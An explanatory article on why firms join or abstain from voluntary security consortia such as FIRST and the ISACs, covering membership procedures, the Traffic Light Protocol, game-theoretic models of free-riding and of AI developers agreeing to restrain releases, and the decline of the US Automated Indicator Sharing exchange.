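# Why firms join or abstain from voluntary industry security consortia

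## What is a voluntary security consortium, and what does a member take on?

A voluntary security consortium is a group that firms may freely join or leave to share security or safety information, or to agree on practices. The older ones deal with computer attacks. Banks warn other banks, and software makers tell one another about flaws in their products. Since 2023, AI developers have formed similar groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Governments have encouraged some of these groups and funded a few, but an eligible firm that abstains, meaning it decides not to join, breaks no rule.

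Suppose criminals email a fake invoice to the staff of one bank. Opening the attachment installs a program that takes orders from a server the criminals control. The bank's security team finds the program, traces the server and blocks it. The criminals then send the same invoice to another bank. If the first bank has shared the server's address and a fingerprint of the file (a short code that identifies it), the second can block both before anyone opens the email. Security staff call such technical signs threat indicators. Without them, the second bank has to repeat the whole investigation, quite possibly after losing money.

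The warning does little for the bank that sends it, because that bank has already been attacked. The sender benefits only if other banks warn it next time.

As a group, though, the firms clearly stand to gain. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a June 2015 economic analysis for the US Congress, lists less duplicated work, faster detection and joint research among the benefits. It also describes a warning that did not help enough. In 2013 attackers took more than 40 million payment card details from the retailer Target. Home Depot then fell to a similar attack, through a supplier with poor security, even though people in the trade had widely discussed the outline of the Target case. Defenders need the details of an attack, and in the breaches that the Congressional Research Service reviewed, most of those came from outside experts,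 not the firms attacked.

### FIRST, and how a team gets in

The oldest large consortium, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), grew out of the response to two computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The first spread to thousands of computers in November 1988 and brought much of the Internet to a halt. By FIRST's own account, the response was uncoordinated, with "much duplicated effort" and conflicting fixes. The US Defense Department's research agency then set up an emergency response center, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. A second worm followed in 1989. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the field, Slayton and Clarke (2020) describe how scientists at different sites analyzed it separately and made small errors that kept them from recognizing that they were all studying the same worm.

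In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other response teams founded what became FIRST, a name they adopted in 1992. It was hardly an industry body at first, since nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies. Companies joined later, but their number grew quickly. Slayton and Clarke count 23 commercial teams among the 59 members by September 1996, more than from any other sector. According to Salivio (2026), in *FIRST announces 2026 cyber security conference trio*, FIRST had more than 837 member teams in 115 countries in March 2026, along with 204 liaisons (individual members) and four associates.

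The people who ran FIRST worried about its growth. The founders had mostly known one another, and a task force on FIRST's future wrote in 1997 that maintaining trust in a more open organization would be "a major challenge". It also expected commercial teams to find cooperation hard, because they compete with each other and promise their customers confidentiality. Some European responders doubted that a worldwide body could maintain trust at all. One of them, Andrew Cormack, suggested that "maybe the concept of trust would not scale" beyond regional groups.

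FIRST's answer was to make newcomers find someone who would vouch for them. Under the 1992 rules an existing member nominated the candidate, and two thirds of the steering committee had to agree. The current procedure, which FIRST (2023) sets out in 15 steps, takes about seven months:

- The candidate finds two full members willing to act as sponsors. Without them the application stops.
- It scores itself on a standard maturity test, with minimum marks on 11 points. It needs, for instance, a mandate from its own management, at least three staff (part-time will do) and a process for handling confidential reports.
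- The main sponsor inspects the candidate's organization, in person or by video, and writes a report. Both sponsors then sign letters saying that they have worked with the candidate and trust it to be "a good contributor".
- FIRST's staff and a membership committee check the file. It then goes to the mailing list of all member teams, where anyone may object, and finally to a vote of the board.

Each member of FIRST is a team, and one company can have several, which is presumably why the main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organization. Because the member is a team, an operations manager usually decides whether to take part from day to day. This manager deals with attacks for a living and may know counterparts at rival firms well.

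Organizations that are interested in the field but run no response team can become associates. According to FIRST (2024), this requires one sponsor and takes about two months.

### Industry centers and vendor groups

The second main type is the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a membership body that collects threat information and distributes it. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed that May, concerned the protection of power, banking, telecommunications and other services that the country depends on. It told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of such systems to create an ISAC, and it left the design to industry. It suggested that the center could be modeled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a technical clearinghouse with no powers of regulation or law enforcement.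 The government preferred voluntary participation and would regulate only if the market failed materially. The directive also ordered a study of the legal liability that firms might incur by sharing information, so concern about lawsuits has existed since the government first called for an ISAC.

The text describes one center for the private sector, but industry built one for each sector. The first large one was FS-ISAC, the financial services center, which dates from 1999. It says its members, in more than 75 countries, have combined assets of $100 trillion. They include banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms and some of their suppliers. Electricity companies, retailers and US state governments have their own centers. Membership doesn't always follow sector lines. Target was the first retailer to join FS-ISAC, and was able to because it owned a bank. Australia's CI-ISAC takes members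 from many critical sectors.

Vendor groups are much smaller, and their members make the products that everyone else has to defend. The main example is the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI), which existed from 2008 to 2021. Microsoft, a founding member, describes it on its *Industry Collaboration* page as a group of technology companies "with mature security response processes". One of ICASI's jobs was to coordinate between vendors when a single flaw affected several of them. Timing matters in such cases because if one company publishes its fix early, attackers can use it to work out the flaw and attack customers of the companies still working on theirs.

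Microsoft also runs MAPP, an early-warning program that gives security software makers details of vulnerabilities before Microsoft's monthly update. MAPP is a single company's program for its partners, not a consortium.

### What members exchange, and how far it may travel

Members most routinely share threat indicators, which FS-ISAC offers in feeds that a bank's systems can take in automatically. They also share vulnerabilities that are not yet public, accounts of how an incident unfolded and what the victim would do differently, and ordinary good practice. This information varies widely in sensitivity. An indicator such as a malicious address reveals almost nothing about the firm that reports it, but an honest account of a break-in may reveal the firm's mistakes, such as ignoring an alarm for three weeks.

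Members therefore need a way to say how far a piece of information may go. Most of this field uses color labels, which FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines. The sender picks the label:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in the room |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
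| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. This describes TLP version 2.0, from August 2022. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that it would switch to this version that November, according to its *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023).

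FIRST states that the labeling protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and the standard contains no penalty for a member that ignores a label. A firm that sends out a RED report therefore relies on the recipients' good faith. This helps justify the seven months of sponsors and site visits, which provide most of the protection a contributor gets.

### Joining, reading and contributing

A firm decides separately whether to join a consortium, whether to read what other members send, and whether to contribute warnings of its own. It can stop after any of these steps. The burden differs a good deal from one step to the next, so a long membership list is a poor guide to how much information members share.

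Joining involves a fee and some paperwork. CI-ISAC scales its fee by revenue. Its *Membership* page lists 2026 fees from $1,500 for an organization with revenue under $10 million to $45,000 for one above $5 billion (presumably in Australian dollars), with targets of $2,500 and $75,000 for 2027. FIRST lets associates choose what they pay, with a minimum of $2,500, or $1,000 for non-profits. An older FIRST flyer, from when the organization had 307 teams, lists full membership at $2,000 a year plus an $800 application fee. FS-ISAC's tiers ranged from free to $49,950 in 2015.

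For a large company these sums are trivial. CI-ISAC's top fee is less than a thousandth of one percent of the revenue of any firm charged it on the basis of revenue. The work that comes with membership may matter more. Someone, probably a lawyer, has to read the membership agreement, and someone has to represent the firm afterwards. FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, an older document, makes a team's representative responsible for voting at meetings, handing out encryption keys and keeping contact details current.

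**Reading** what the consortium sends takes staff time. FS-ISAC's 2024 list of benefits includes alerts, technical reports, threat calls twice a month, working groups and exercises, but these protect a bank only if its staff have time to act on them. The larger tiers also get more, with unlimited accounts for the intelligence service in the top tier, compared with 25 accounts and an extra charge for automated feeds in a lower one. Some of what arrives will be irrelevant to a given firm or too hard to apply. A small firm without a security team can be a member in good standing and still get very little out of it.

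**Contributing** takes work and exposes a firm to risk. Staff have to write up the incident while they are still dealing with it, and remove customers' personal data and trade secrets. Lawyers may want to review the report, since firms worry about privacy and antitrust law. If the report leaks, customers might leave, the share price might fall, or the attackers might learn what the defenders know. Even if it doesn't leak, competitors get for free what the firm learned at its own expense. The Congressional Research Service saw some evidence that firms exaggerate these dangers, but thought the fears may be the main reason they don't share. It cites a complaint from the ISACs' council that the benefits of sharing are hard to identify, while the costs are direct and easy to foresee.

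Weighing these burdens, a firm may be tempted to join and read what others report without sharing anything itself. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. A firm that joins but does not share is a non-contributing member. The term does not necessarily imply fault, since the firm may simply have seen nothing worth reporting.

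A firm outside the consortium has a harder time free-riding, because the consortium can keep its warnings from non-members. Many members can also read the same warning without using it up, and a benefit with these two properties is called a club good. At FIRST, only members get the mailing lists, the directory of teams and the threat-sharing platform.

The exclusion is often partial. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, moved to paid membership in 2025 as its federal funding ran out. The *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from CIS, the non-profit that runs the center, lists what organizations still get without paying. They get cleaned-up analysis about two weeks after members do, and advisories typically within 72 hours. The free indicators come from open sources or have stopped turning up in members' cases. An address that attackers abandoned last week is of little use,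 so the delay keeps much of the benefit from organizations that don't pay.

Fees exclude firms that don't pay, but they don't stop members from using what others share without contributing. To prevent that, a consortium would need a contribution rule, which ties a member's access to what it supplies. The fee schedules above contain no such rule. FS-ISAC sets a firm's tier by its industry and size, and CI-ISAC gives every tier the same core services. FIRST comes a little closer. Applicants must state what they intend to contribute, and the maturity test includes contact with other teams and contributing "when feasible", but FIRST uses these only at admission to judge how a team is likely to behave. After that, it tells members that the value of joining depends on the effort they put in, but doesn't require them to contribute.

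Membership can give firms something to show customers and regulators, and the firms with the weakest records may want it most. Adverse selection is the tendency of a voluntary program to attract such firms because they gain most from the label. Open enrollment with a fee does nothing to prevent it. FIRST's procedure offers some protection because a team must let another team inspect it and then persuade two teams to sign before it can join.

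## What does economic theory predict about joining and free-riding?

Economists analyze these choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Game theory reduces a firm's situation to a few numbers, which makes it easy to see what would have to change for the firm to act differently. The earliest models of threat sharing had two firms. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey of the field, lists 12 studies, and the later ones cover larger groups that send their reports through a trusted third party.

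### Ten firms with one warning each

Suppose a consortium has ten members and a negligible membership fee, and each member has one warning it could share. Sharing a warning costs a firm $3,000, counting staff time, legal review and the risk of a leak. The warning is worth $1,000 to each of the other nine members, but the sender gains nothing by sharing it.

If all ten members share, each receives nine warnings worth 1 each, loses 3 by sharing its own, and ends up with 6. If one member stops sharing but still reads the others' warnings, it avoids the loss of 3 and ends up with 9. The others each receive one warning fewer and drop from 6 to 5. If every member reasons this way, nobody shares and everybody gets 0.

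Keeping quiet saves a firm 3 however many others share, so a firm that considers only this one exchange should keep quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a choice that is better for it whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off when they all make that choice. The waste is large here because each warning costs 3 to supply and produces benefits worth 9.

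The temptation to keep quiet grows with the cost of sharing. If software strips out customer data and sends a malicious address automatically, sharing might cost 0.1 instead of 3. The firm would still gain by keeping quiet, but habit or a sense of obligation to colleagues at other banks could outweigh such a small gain. An honest account of a break-in might cost 5 or 8, so one would expect members to share addresses and file fingerprints much more readily than accounts of their own mistakes. If a report cost more than 9, the group as a whole would be better off without it.

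In 2015 the Congressional Research Service found no existing mechanism that rewarded firms for sharing. The consortium could create one by requiring members to contribute and shutting out any member it catches withholding. A free-rider would then get 9 if it escapes notice and 0 if it is caught. If the probability of being caught is p, free-riding is worth 9 × (1 − p) on average, while sharing is worth 6. Sharing is worth at least as much as free-riding when p is one third or higher, so the rule can work even if the consortium misses most free-riders.

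That calculation assumes that the other nine members all share. In a new consortium few do, so losing access to the mailing list is a small penalty. The table shows what one firm gets, depending on how many others share.

| Other members who share | The firm shares | It withholds and keeps access | It withholds and loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
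| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the consortium catches every free-rider, a firm only breaks even once three others share. The first firm to contribute loses 3 and gets nothing in return. A contribution rule therefore makes it stable for everyone to share, but having no one share is also stable, so a new consortium has to move firms from not sharing to sharing. This is easier if the founders already know and trust one another, as most of FIRST's did.

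Catching free-riders is hard because a silent member may have had nothing to report. If the consortium sets a reporting quota, a member can fill it with addresses that attackers have already abandoned.

*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats the problem as a repeated game, in which members can respond to one another's past behavior. In the ten-firm example, suppose that everyone stops sharing for good as soon as one member free-rides. That member gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, while a member that keeps sharing gets 6 every round. If there is always a chance δ of another round, the expected total from sharing is 6 / (1 − δ), which is more than 9 when δ is above one third. Almost any lasting group would meet that condition, provided its members could see who had shared. Naghizadeh and Liu show that a monitor who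 rates members can provide this information. Without a monitor, members can get a similar effect by telling one another whom they believe to be keeping the agreement.

Suppose one of the ten firms is small and has few systems to protect, so each warning is worth only 0.3 to it. The other firms' nine warnings are worth 2.7 to it, but it would have to spend 3 to contribute its own. If the consortium strictly enforces a contribution rule, the small firm stays out. Without the rule, it would join, read the warnings and gain 2.7 without making the others worse off.

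The other nine firms lose more from the small firm's absence than it does, because each misses a warning worth 1. Help worth slightly more than 0.3 would persuade the small firm to contribute, which is about 0.03 from each of the nine. Fees that rise with revenue, like CI-ISAC's, make joining cheaper for a small firm but don't reduce the work of writing a report. Having someone from the consortium write the report for the firm would probably help more.

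### When shared information replaces spending

The ten-firm example simply assumes that a warning has a certain value. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, work the value out from what firms spend on protection. They consider two firms, each with one set of data to protect, such as its customer records. A break-in would cost a firm a fixed sum L. The chance of one, P, depends on the firm's own security spending, x, and on what arrives from its partner, y. If the partner shares half of what it learns, y is half of the partner's spending. Each firm chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

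P(x, y) × L + x

This is the expected loss plus the security bill. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected losses.

The results depend heavily on some of the model's assumptions. It assumes that each extra dollar a firm spends on security reduces its risk, but by less than the dollar before. Information from the partner never makes a firm's own spending more useful, and usually makes it less so. The model also assumes that sharing costs nothing and that neither firm gains or loses when the other has a break-in. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out such gains and losses because a firm that wins customers when its rival is attacked has an obvious motive to withhold warnings, and they were looking for subtler motives.

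The model starts with a consortium that decides how much each firm shares and can enforce it. In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of the partner's information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If two identical firms would each spend $10,000 alone, and each shares half of what it learns, then each spends about $6,700 and receives about $3,300 worth of information. Each firm is as secure as it would have been alone but spends about $3,300 less.

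Under other assumptions about how protection works, sharing can make firms more secure. In one formula that Gordon and colleagues use, the chance of a break-in is P = 1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is a firm's own spending and y is the amount of the other firm's spending that it benefits from through sharing, both in thousands of dollars. If a break-in would cost $100,000, a firm on its own spends $9,000 and faces a 10% chance of one. If both firms share three quarters of what they learn, each spends only $4,000, and the chance drops to 5%. Each firm's total expected cost falls from $19,000 to $9,000. The first dollars a firm spends remove a larger share of the remaining risk than later dollars do, so a firm cutting its budget fairly soon reaches the point where the next dollar is worth keeping, and it is still safer than before.

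Security can also fall when firms share information. Gordon and colleagues show this with a formula in which each extra dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. For the same possible loss, a firm on its own spends about $1,700, and the chance of a break-in is 0.00185. When its partner shares information worth $1,000, the firm cuts its own spending to about $1,560, and the chance rises to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it saves $140 and its expected losses rise by only about $8.

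Whether sharing makes a firm safer depends on what one more dollar of security spending would save once the firm has cut its budget to the point where it is exactly as safe as it was without sharing. If that dollar would save more than it did before sharing, the firm keeps some of the benefit as extra safety. If it would save less, the firm cuts further and ends up less safe. It isn't clear which case is more common in practice, and the fall in safety in the example is tiny. Firms always come out ahead on cost in this model, since they could keep their old budget and be safer for free, but a government that encourages sharing to reduce break-ins may get smaller security budgets instead.

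Gordon and colleagues then remove the enforcement and let each firm decide how much to share. They find that neither firm shares anything, because a firm that shares more causes its partner to spend less on security, and the partner then has less to share in return. Leaks and the work of writing reports can't explain the result, since the model includes neither.

In the example with the 5% risk, both firms share three quarters of what they learn, and each has a total expected cost of $9,000. If firm A stops sharing and firm B does not, B receives nothing and goes back to spending $9,000 on security, which raises its total cost to $19,000. A gets three quarters of what B learns from this larger budget, and its own total cost falls to about $6,200. Sharing is free in the model, so B loses nothing by continuing to share. In reality, any small cost would make it stop, and both firms would then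 be back at $19,000.

Even if sharing were perfectly enforced, the firms would spend too little on security, because each considers only its own losses when it sets its budget and ignores the protection its spending gives the other.

Gordon and colleagues examine a remedy in which the consortium charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer. It also pays each member a fixed subsidy, equal to the losses expected if all members shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm that withholds a warning then pays for the break-in that follows. If all members share and spend as they should, charges and subsidies cancel out on average. The scheme works in theory, but the consortium would have to verify every loss and know how likely each member was to suffer one, and a bank would have to agree to pay for its rival's break-in. A later proposal for mutual insurance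 among FS-ISAC's members has a similar aim.

Making sharing compulsory is a simpler idea, but it is much harder to require useful reports than to require firms to file them. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models competing firms that each hold part of the evidence about risky customers, and finds that a mandate can backfire if it ignores the competition between them. In its simulations, compulsory sharing without better incentives is barely better than no sharing. The model concerns financial crime, though the paper extends its principles to threat data.

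### When shared information attracts customers

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes the competition between firms that Gordon and colleagues left out, and reaches almost the opposite result. In the model, two firms sell similar products. Each first decides how much to spend on security and what fraction of its security information to share, and then both set their prices.

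In this model, customers buy more from a firm that spends more on security. They also have more confidence in a firm when its rival shares information with it, because the firm can then prevent attacks more effectively. Sharing is also risky, since a leak would drive away some of the sharing firm's customers, some of them to its rival. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a real dispute over an alleged leak. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, the emergency response center, of passing its vulnerability reports to outsiders, and eventually broke off relations.

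A firm can gain from making its rival look safer because the rival then raises its price. When firm A shares security information, demand for firm B's product rises and B charges more, so A can raise its own price without losing customers to B. A shares more until the risk of leaks cancels the gain from this softer price competition. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leaks matter little when a firm shares nothing and a great deal when it shares everything, so in their model both firms always share some information but never all of it.

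They also find that sharing and security spending are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of either, it becomes worthwhile for the other to do more of both. A firm that receives more information raises its security budget, whereas in the model of Gordon and colleagues it cut its budget, because here security brings in customers as well as preventing losses. A firm that commits before its rival decides will share more than it would if they decided at the same time, because it knows that the rival will then share more too. Both then make higher profits. This could be one reason why a large company would found a consortium rather than wait for another firm to do so.

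One of the more surprising predictions is that sharing is worth more when the two products are close substitutes. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose the damage from leaks depends only on how much a firm itself shares, s, and grows with the square of it, as γs². For a given level of security spending, t, each firm then shares

s = (b₂ / b₁) × (d × t / 4γ)

Here b₁ is how strongly a firm's sales react to its own price, b₂ is how strongly they react to its rival's price, and d is the reassurance customers get from the rival's information. If the products are unrelated, b₂ is zero and the firm shares nothing, because it gains nothing when the other firm raises its price. The more similar the products are, the closer b₂ is to b₁ and the more both firms share. Two banks on the same street would share more than a bank and a shipping line. Gal-Or and Ghose compare this sharing to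 the frequent flyer programs that airlines created to escape price wars.

They also predict that large firms will spend more on security and share more, because a small rise in price or demand brings in more money for a firm with many sales. Large firms also have more reason to take part in the ten-firm example, but there the small firm stays out because each warning protects less.

These results depend heavily on how customers react. If sharing with a rival reduced the rival's demand instead of raising it, neither firm would share anything. The assumption that sharing raises demand seems doubtful for banks, because few depositors know whether their own bank reports attacks to FS-ISAC, and fewer still know whether a competing bank does. It is more plausible for companies that sell security products to large corporations, which have their own experts. Gal-Or and Ghose use such companies as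 their example, in particular the members of IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center.

Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the cost of security doesn't grow with the number of customers. This assumption fails if, for example, a bank pays an outside company to protect each account. Shared information that makes protection cheaper then lowers the rival's cost per customer, so the rival can cut its prices. Gal-Or and Ghose show that firms share less in this case. If the effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm leads to less by the other, and free-riding returns. For more sharing by one firm to encourage more by the other, a firm must also not lose too many customers when its rival becomes more secure.

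Finally, Gal-Or and Ghose assume in their model that firms share truthfully, a limitation they acknowledge. A firm could claim to share half of its information and send the half that is of no use to others.

Even under these favorable assumptions, firms that decide separately share too little. They would share more if a consortium set their security budgets and level of sharing to maximize their joint profit, and the level of sharing that is best for society, including customers, is higher still. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage such coordination, as long as the members don't use it to fix prices.

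The two models differ most clearly on whether a firm does less or more in response to its partner's information. Theory can't settle this, but surveys of members can at least show whether large firms and close competitors do share more.

### How free-riding plays out over time

Both models describe the stable outcome but not how long it takes to get there. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, simulated the process month by month. They used system dynamics, a method that represents an organization as a set of feedback loops and calculates how they change over time.

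*Organizational Participation in Cooperative Cyber Security* (Bier, 2012), the earliest version, models two organizations whose security teams do some of the same work. In the model, the organizations want to cooperate more if cooperation has saved them effort, and trust grows as the agreement lasts. But success also makes them less inclined to cooperate, because an organization that feels safer sees less need for help.

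In the simulation, two organizations started with no agreement. When they faced similar threats, cooperation grew slowly for the first year and a half, sustained mainly by a belief that it would help. Once the savings became visible, it grew faster for a few years and then leveled off. When one organization faced much heavier attacks than the other, the agreement was weaker, because the safer organization had less to gain and both had to consent to closer cooperation. Bier concluded that a program's success probably depends on whether benefits appear before the participants lose interest.

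In *Validating a Hybrid Cognitive-System Dynamics Model of Team Interaction*, Bier and Bernard (2014) studied a training competition in which teams solve security problems for points, to learn how security staff decide whether to cooperate. They interviewed many participants briefly and three at length, then used what they learned to simulate six teams. The simulated teams cooperated more when they were stuck or when cooperation had recently helped them. They returned to their own work when time was short or another team had a similar score. Cooperation stopped benefiting the teams once about half the effort they put into cooperating went to coordination.

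*Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* (Naugle, Silva and Aamir, 2017; Naugle is the same researcher as Bier) models a program in which managers and security staff at several organizations make their own decisions about the program. In the model, free-riding made sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on, but cost savings and the perceived usefulness of the information were still likely to make the program a success later.

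This result is more hopeful than the ten-firm example, where free-riding leaves everyone with nothing. The difference is presumably that the simulated people decide largely by whether sharing has been useful lately, and don't calculate each time what they could save by keeping quiet. Real managers may well behave like that, but the evidence is thin. Bier and Bernard turned to a training game because few working programs existed, and the people in them were reluctant to explain how the programs worked. The eighteen-month figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of when a real consortium will take off. It seems safer to conclude that free-riding does most of its damage early, when members have seen few benefits and are most likely to give up.

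### Agreeing to hold back

Besides sharing information, competitors might agree to delay or limit the development or release of a product, which is called agreed restraint. Suppose four AI developers promise to hold back their next models until they have tested them more thoroughly. If all four keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one breaks it by releasing early, that firm takes the market and gets 6. If all four break it, each gets 2. A firm that keeps the promise gets 0 whenever at least one other firm breaks it.

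| | The other three hold back | The other three race |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The firm races | 6 | 2 |

Racing is better for the firm in both columns, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma, but a single defection does much more harm than in the sharing game. When one of ten members stopped sharing, the others' payoffs dropped from 6 to 5. Here, a single racer reduces the others' payoffs from 4 to 0. A sharing consortium can survive quite a few abstentions. If only five of the ten firms contributed, each of the five would still gain 4 from the others' warnings and lose 3 by sharing, for a net gain of 1. But restraint fails if any one of the four firms races, even one that never joined the agreement.

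A racing firm is also harder to punish than a free-rider in a consortium. A consortium's warnings are a club good, so it can take a free-rider off the mailing list and carry on without it. It cannot take back what a racing firm gains from its rivals' delay. The rivals can threaten to race as well, but if they do, they give up the payoff of 4 they were trying to protect.

The game changes if a firm that races alone gets 3 instead of 6 and the other payoffs stay the same. This might happen because customers distrust a hasty release, or because an accident would hurt the firm itself. If the others hold back, the firm now prefers to hold back too, since 4 is more than 3. If the others race, it still prefers to race, since 2 is more than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where all four firms hold back and one where all four race. Which one occurs depends on trust, because a firm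 no longer gains by racing alone but may still race if it fears that another firm will.

Suppose a firm gets 4 if all four firms hold back, 3 if it alone races, 2 if it races and at least one other firm does too, and 0 if it holds back while another firm races. If q is its estimate of the chance that all three others will hold back, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). The firm therefore does better by holding back only if q is above two thirds. If the three others decide independently, it has to be about 87% sure of each of them. In a group of ten firms with the same payoffs, it would have to be about 96% sure of each.

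So restraint gets harder as the group grows, whereas sharing, in some respects, gets easier. With 100 members instead of ten, a free-rider that the consortium shuts out loses 99 warnings, and the consortium needs to catch only about 3% of free-riders to make sharing pay. (Spotting them may be harder in a crowd, of course.)

People who disagree about whether an AI race is avoidable often disagree about the payoff in the lower left corner of the table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing between states is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the gains from racing may be smaller than they look and the risks larger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and its rivals to build superintelligent AI would be a trust dilemma. A state that raced ahead might provoke an attack, lose control of the system or undermine its own democracy, so winning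 would be worth much less than it seems. Both papers are about governments, and a company doesn't face all of these dangers. The argument applies to a company only if the company believes that racing puts its own business at risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. In their model, two firms care only about profit, and each can develop at any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk until safety has caught up.

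If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the trust game. Pacing requires a disaster risk at least as large as the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. For example, if full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half that speed, the firms give up growth of 5% a year by pacing, so the risk of disaster has to be at least about 5% a year. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

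Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product. The longer a firm can develop in secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it is to break away.

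## Which firms join, and how much do members share?

A membership figure means little without the number of firms that could have joined, which consortia seldom report. FIRST has about seven member teams per country. Even a very small team can qualify, so presumably a great many eligible teams haven't applied.

The membership of Switzerland's national ISAC, the Reporting and Analysis Centre for Information Assurance (MELANI), gives a rough idea of which industries join. In 2017 it had 424 members, all senior managers responsible for security at their organizations. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, a working paper by Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, lists 38% of members as coming from banking and finance, 26% from government and 11% from energy. Telecommunications, insurance and transport had 6% each, and health had 3%. Switzerland has a lot of banks, which may partly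 explain why finance had the largest share. But finance was also the industry most willing to join when MELANI started, even though banking secrecy makes it hard for Swiss banks to share anything about clients.

Small firms are harder to recruit. *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing*, Robinson and Disley's 2010 study for the EU's network security agency, ENISA, cites a 2004 US government survey of 15 ISACs. The survey found that small organizations needed help with security but lacked the resources to contribute or pay. FS-ISAC responded by offering a free basic service.

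### A free exchange that lost two thirds of its participants

Firms don't necessarily join when membership is free. Since March 2016 the US government has run a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in which participants' computers send and receive threat indicators. Congress had called for it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also gives legal protection to companies that share. Any company or public body, including foreign ones, may take part after signing an agreement.

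A government agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), runs the exchange, so the exchange is not an industry consortium. But companies are free to join or leave, and the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the exchange every two years, which has produced an unusually detailed public record. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 indicator count, which comes from its *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

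| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

At its peak in 2020, the exchange had only 252 non-federal participants. By 2024 it had 87. It reaches more organizations than that, because some participants are ISACs or security companies that pass the data on to their own members and customers. Still, the exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024.

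In a September 2024 audit, the DHS OIG attributed the decline largely to poor recruitment. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA had no strategy for finding and keeping organizations that would supply data. In May 2022 it stopped promoting the exchange without explaining why. One major stakeholder learned of the exchange only through its own research.

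Something else probably caused the largest drop, because the number of participants halved between 2020 and 2021, before CISA stopped its promotion. The exchange had also grown quickly in 2017 and 2018, when it had no dedicated staff and its manager spent first 50% and then 20% of her time on it.

### Who supplies the data

Very few participants shared indicators with CISA, even while the exchange was growing. DHS OIG reported that 2 of 188 participants did so in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018. CISA could still send out millions of indicators because it also drew on commercial sources and declassified intelligence.

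Auditors spoke to 14 participants about the support they received. Three described technical problems such as incompatible file formats, and another three wanted training in how to use the indicators and send information back. Such companies may be willing to contribute but unable to.

The indicators participants received also gave them little reason to make the effort. Of 17 participants that commented on quality, 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide how to respond. A bank that receives a malicious address, for example, may need to know what kind of attack it belongs to and whether anyone has seen it recently. Some of the indicators were false alarms. Only five of the 17 called the program effective or helpful. The auditors thought quality was poor mainly because so few participants contributed, but poor quality presumably discouraged contributions too. Participants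 made the same complaint about missing background two years later, according to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022).

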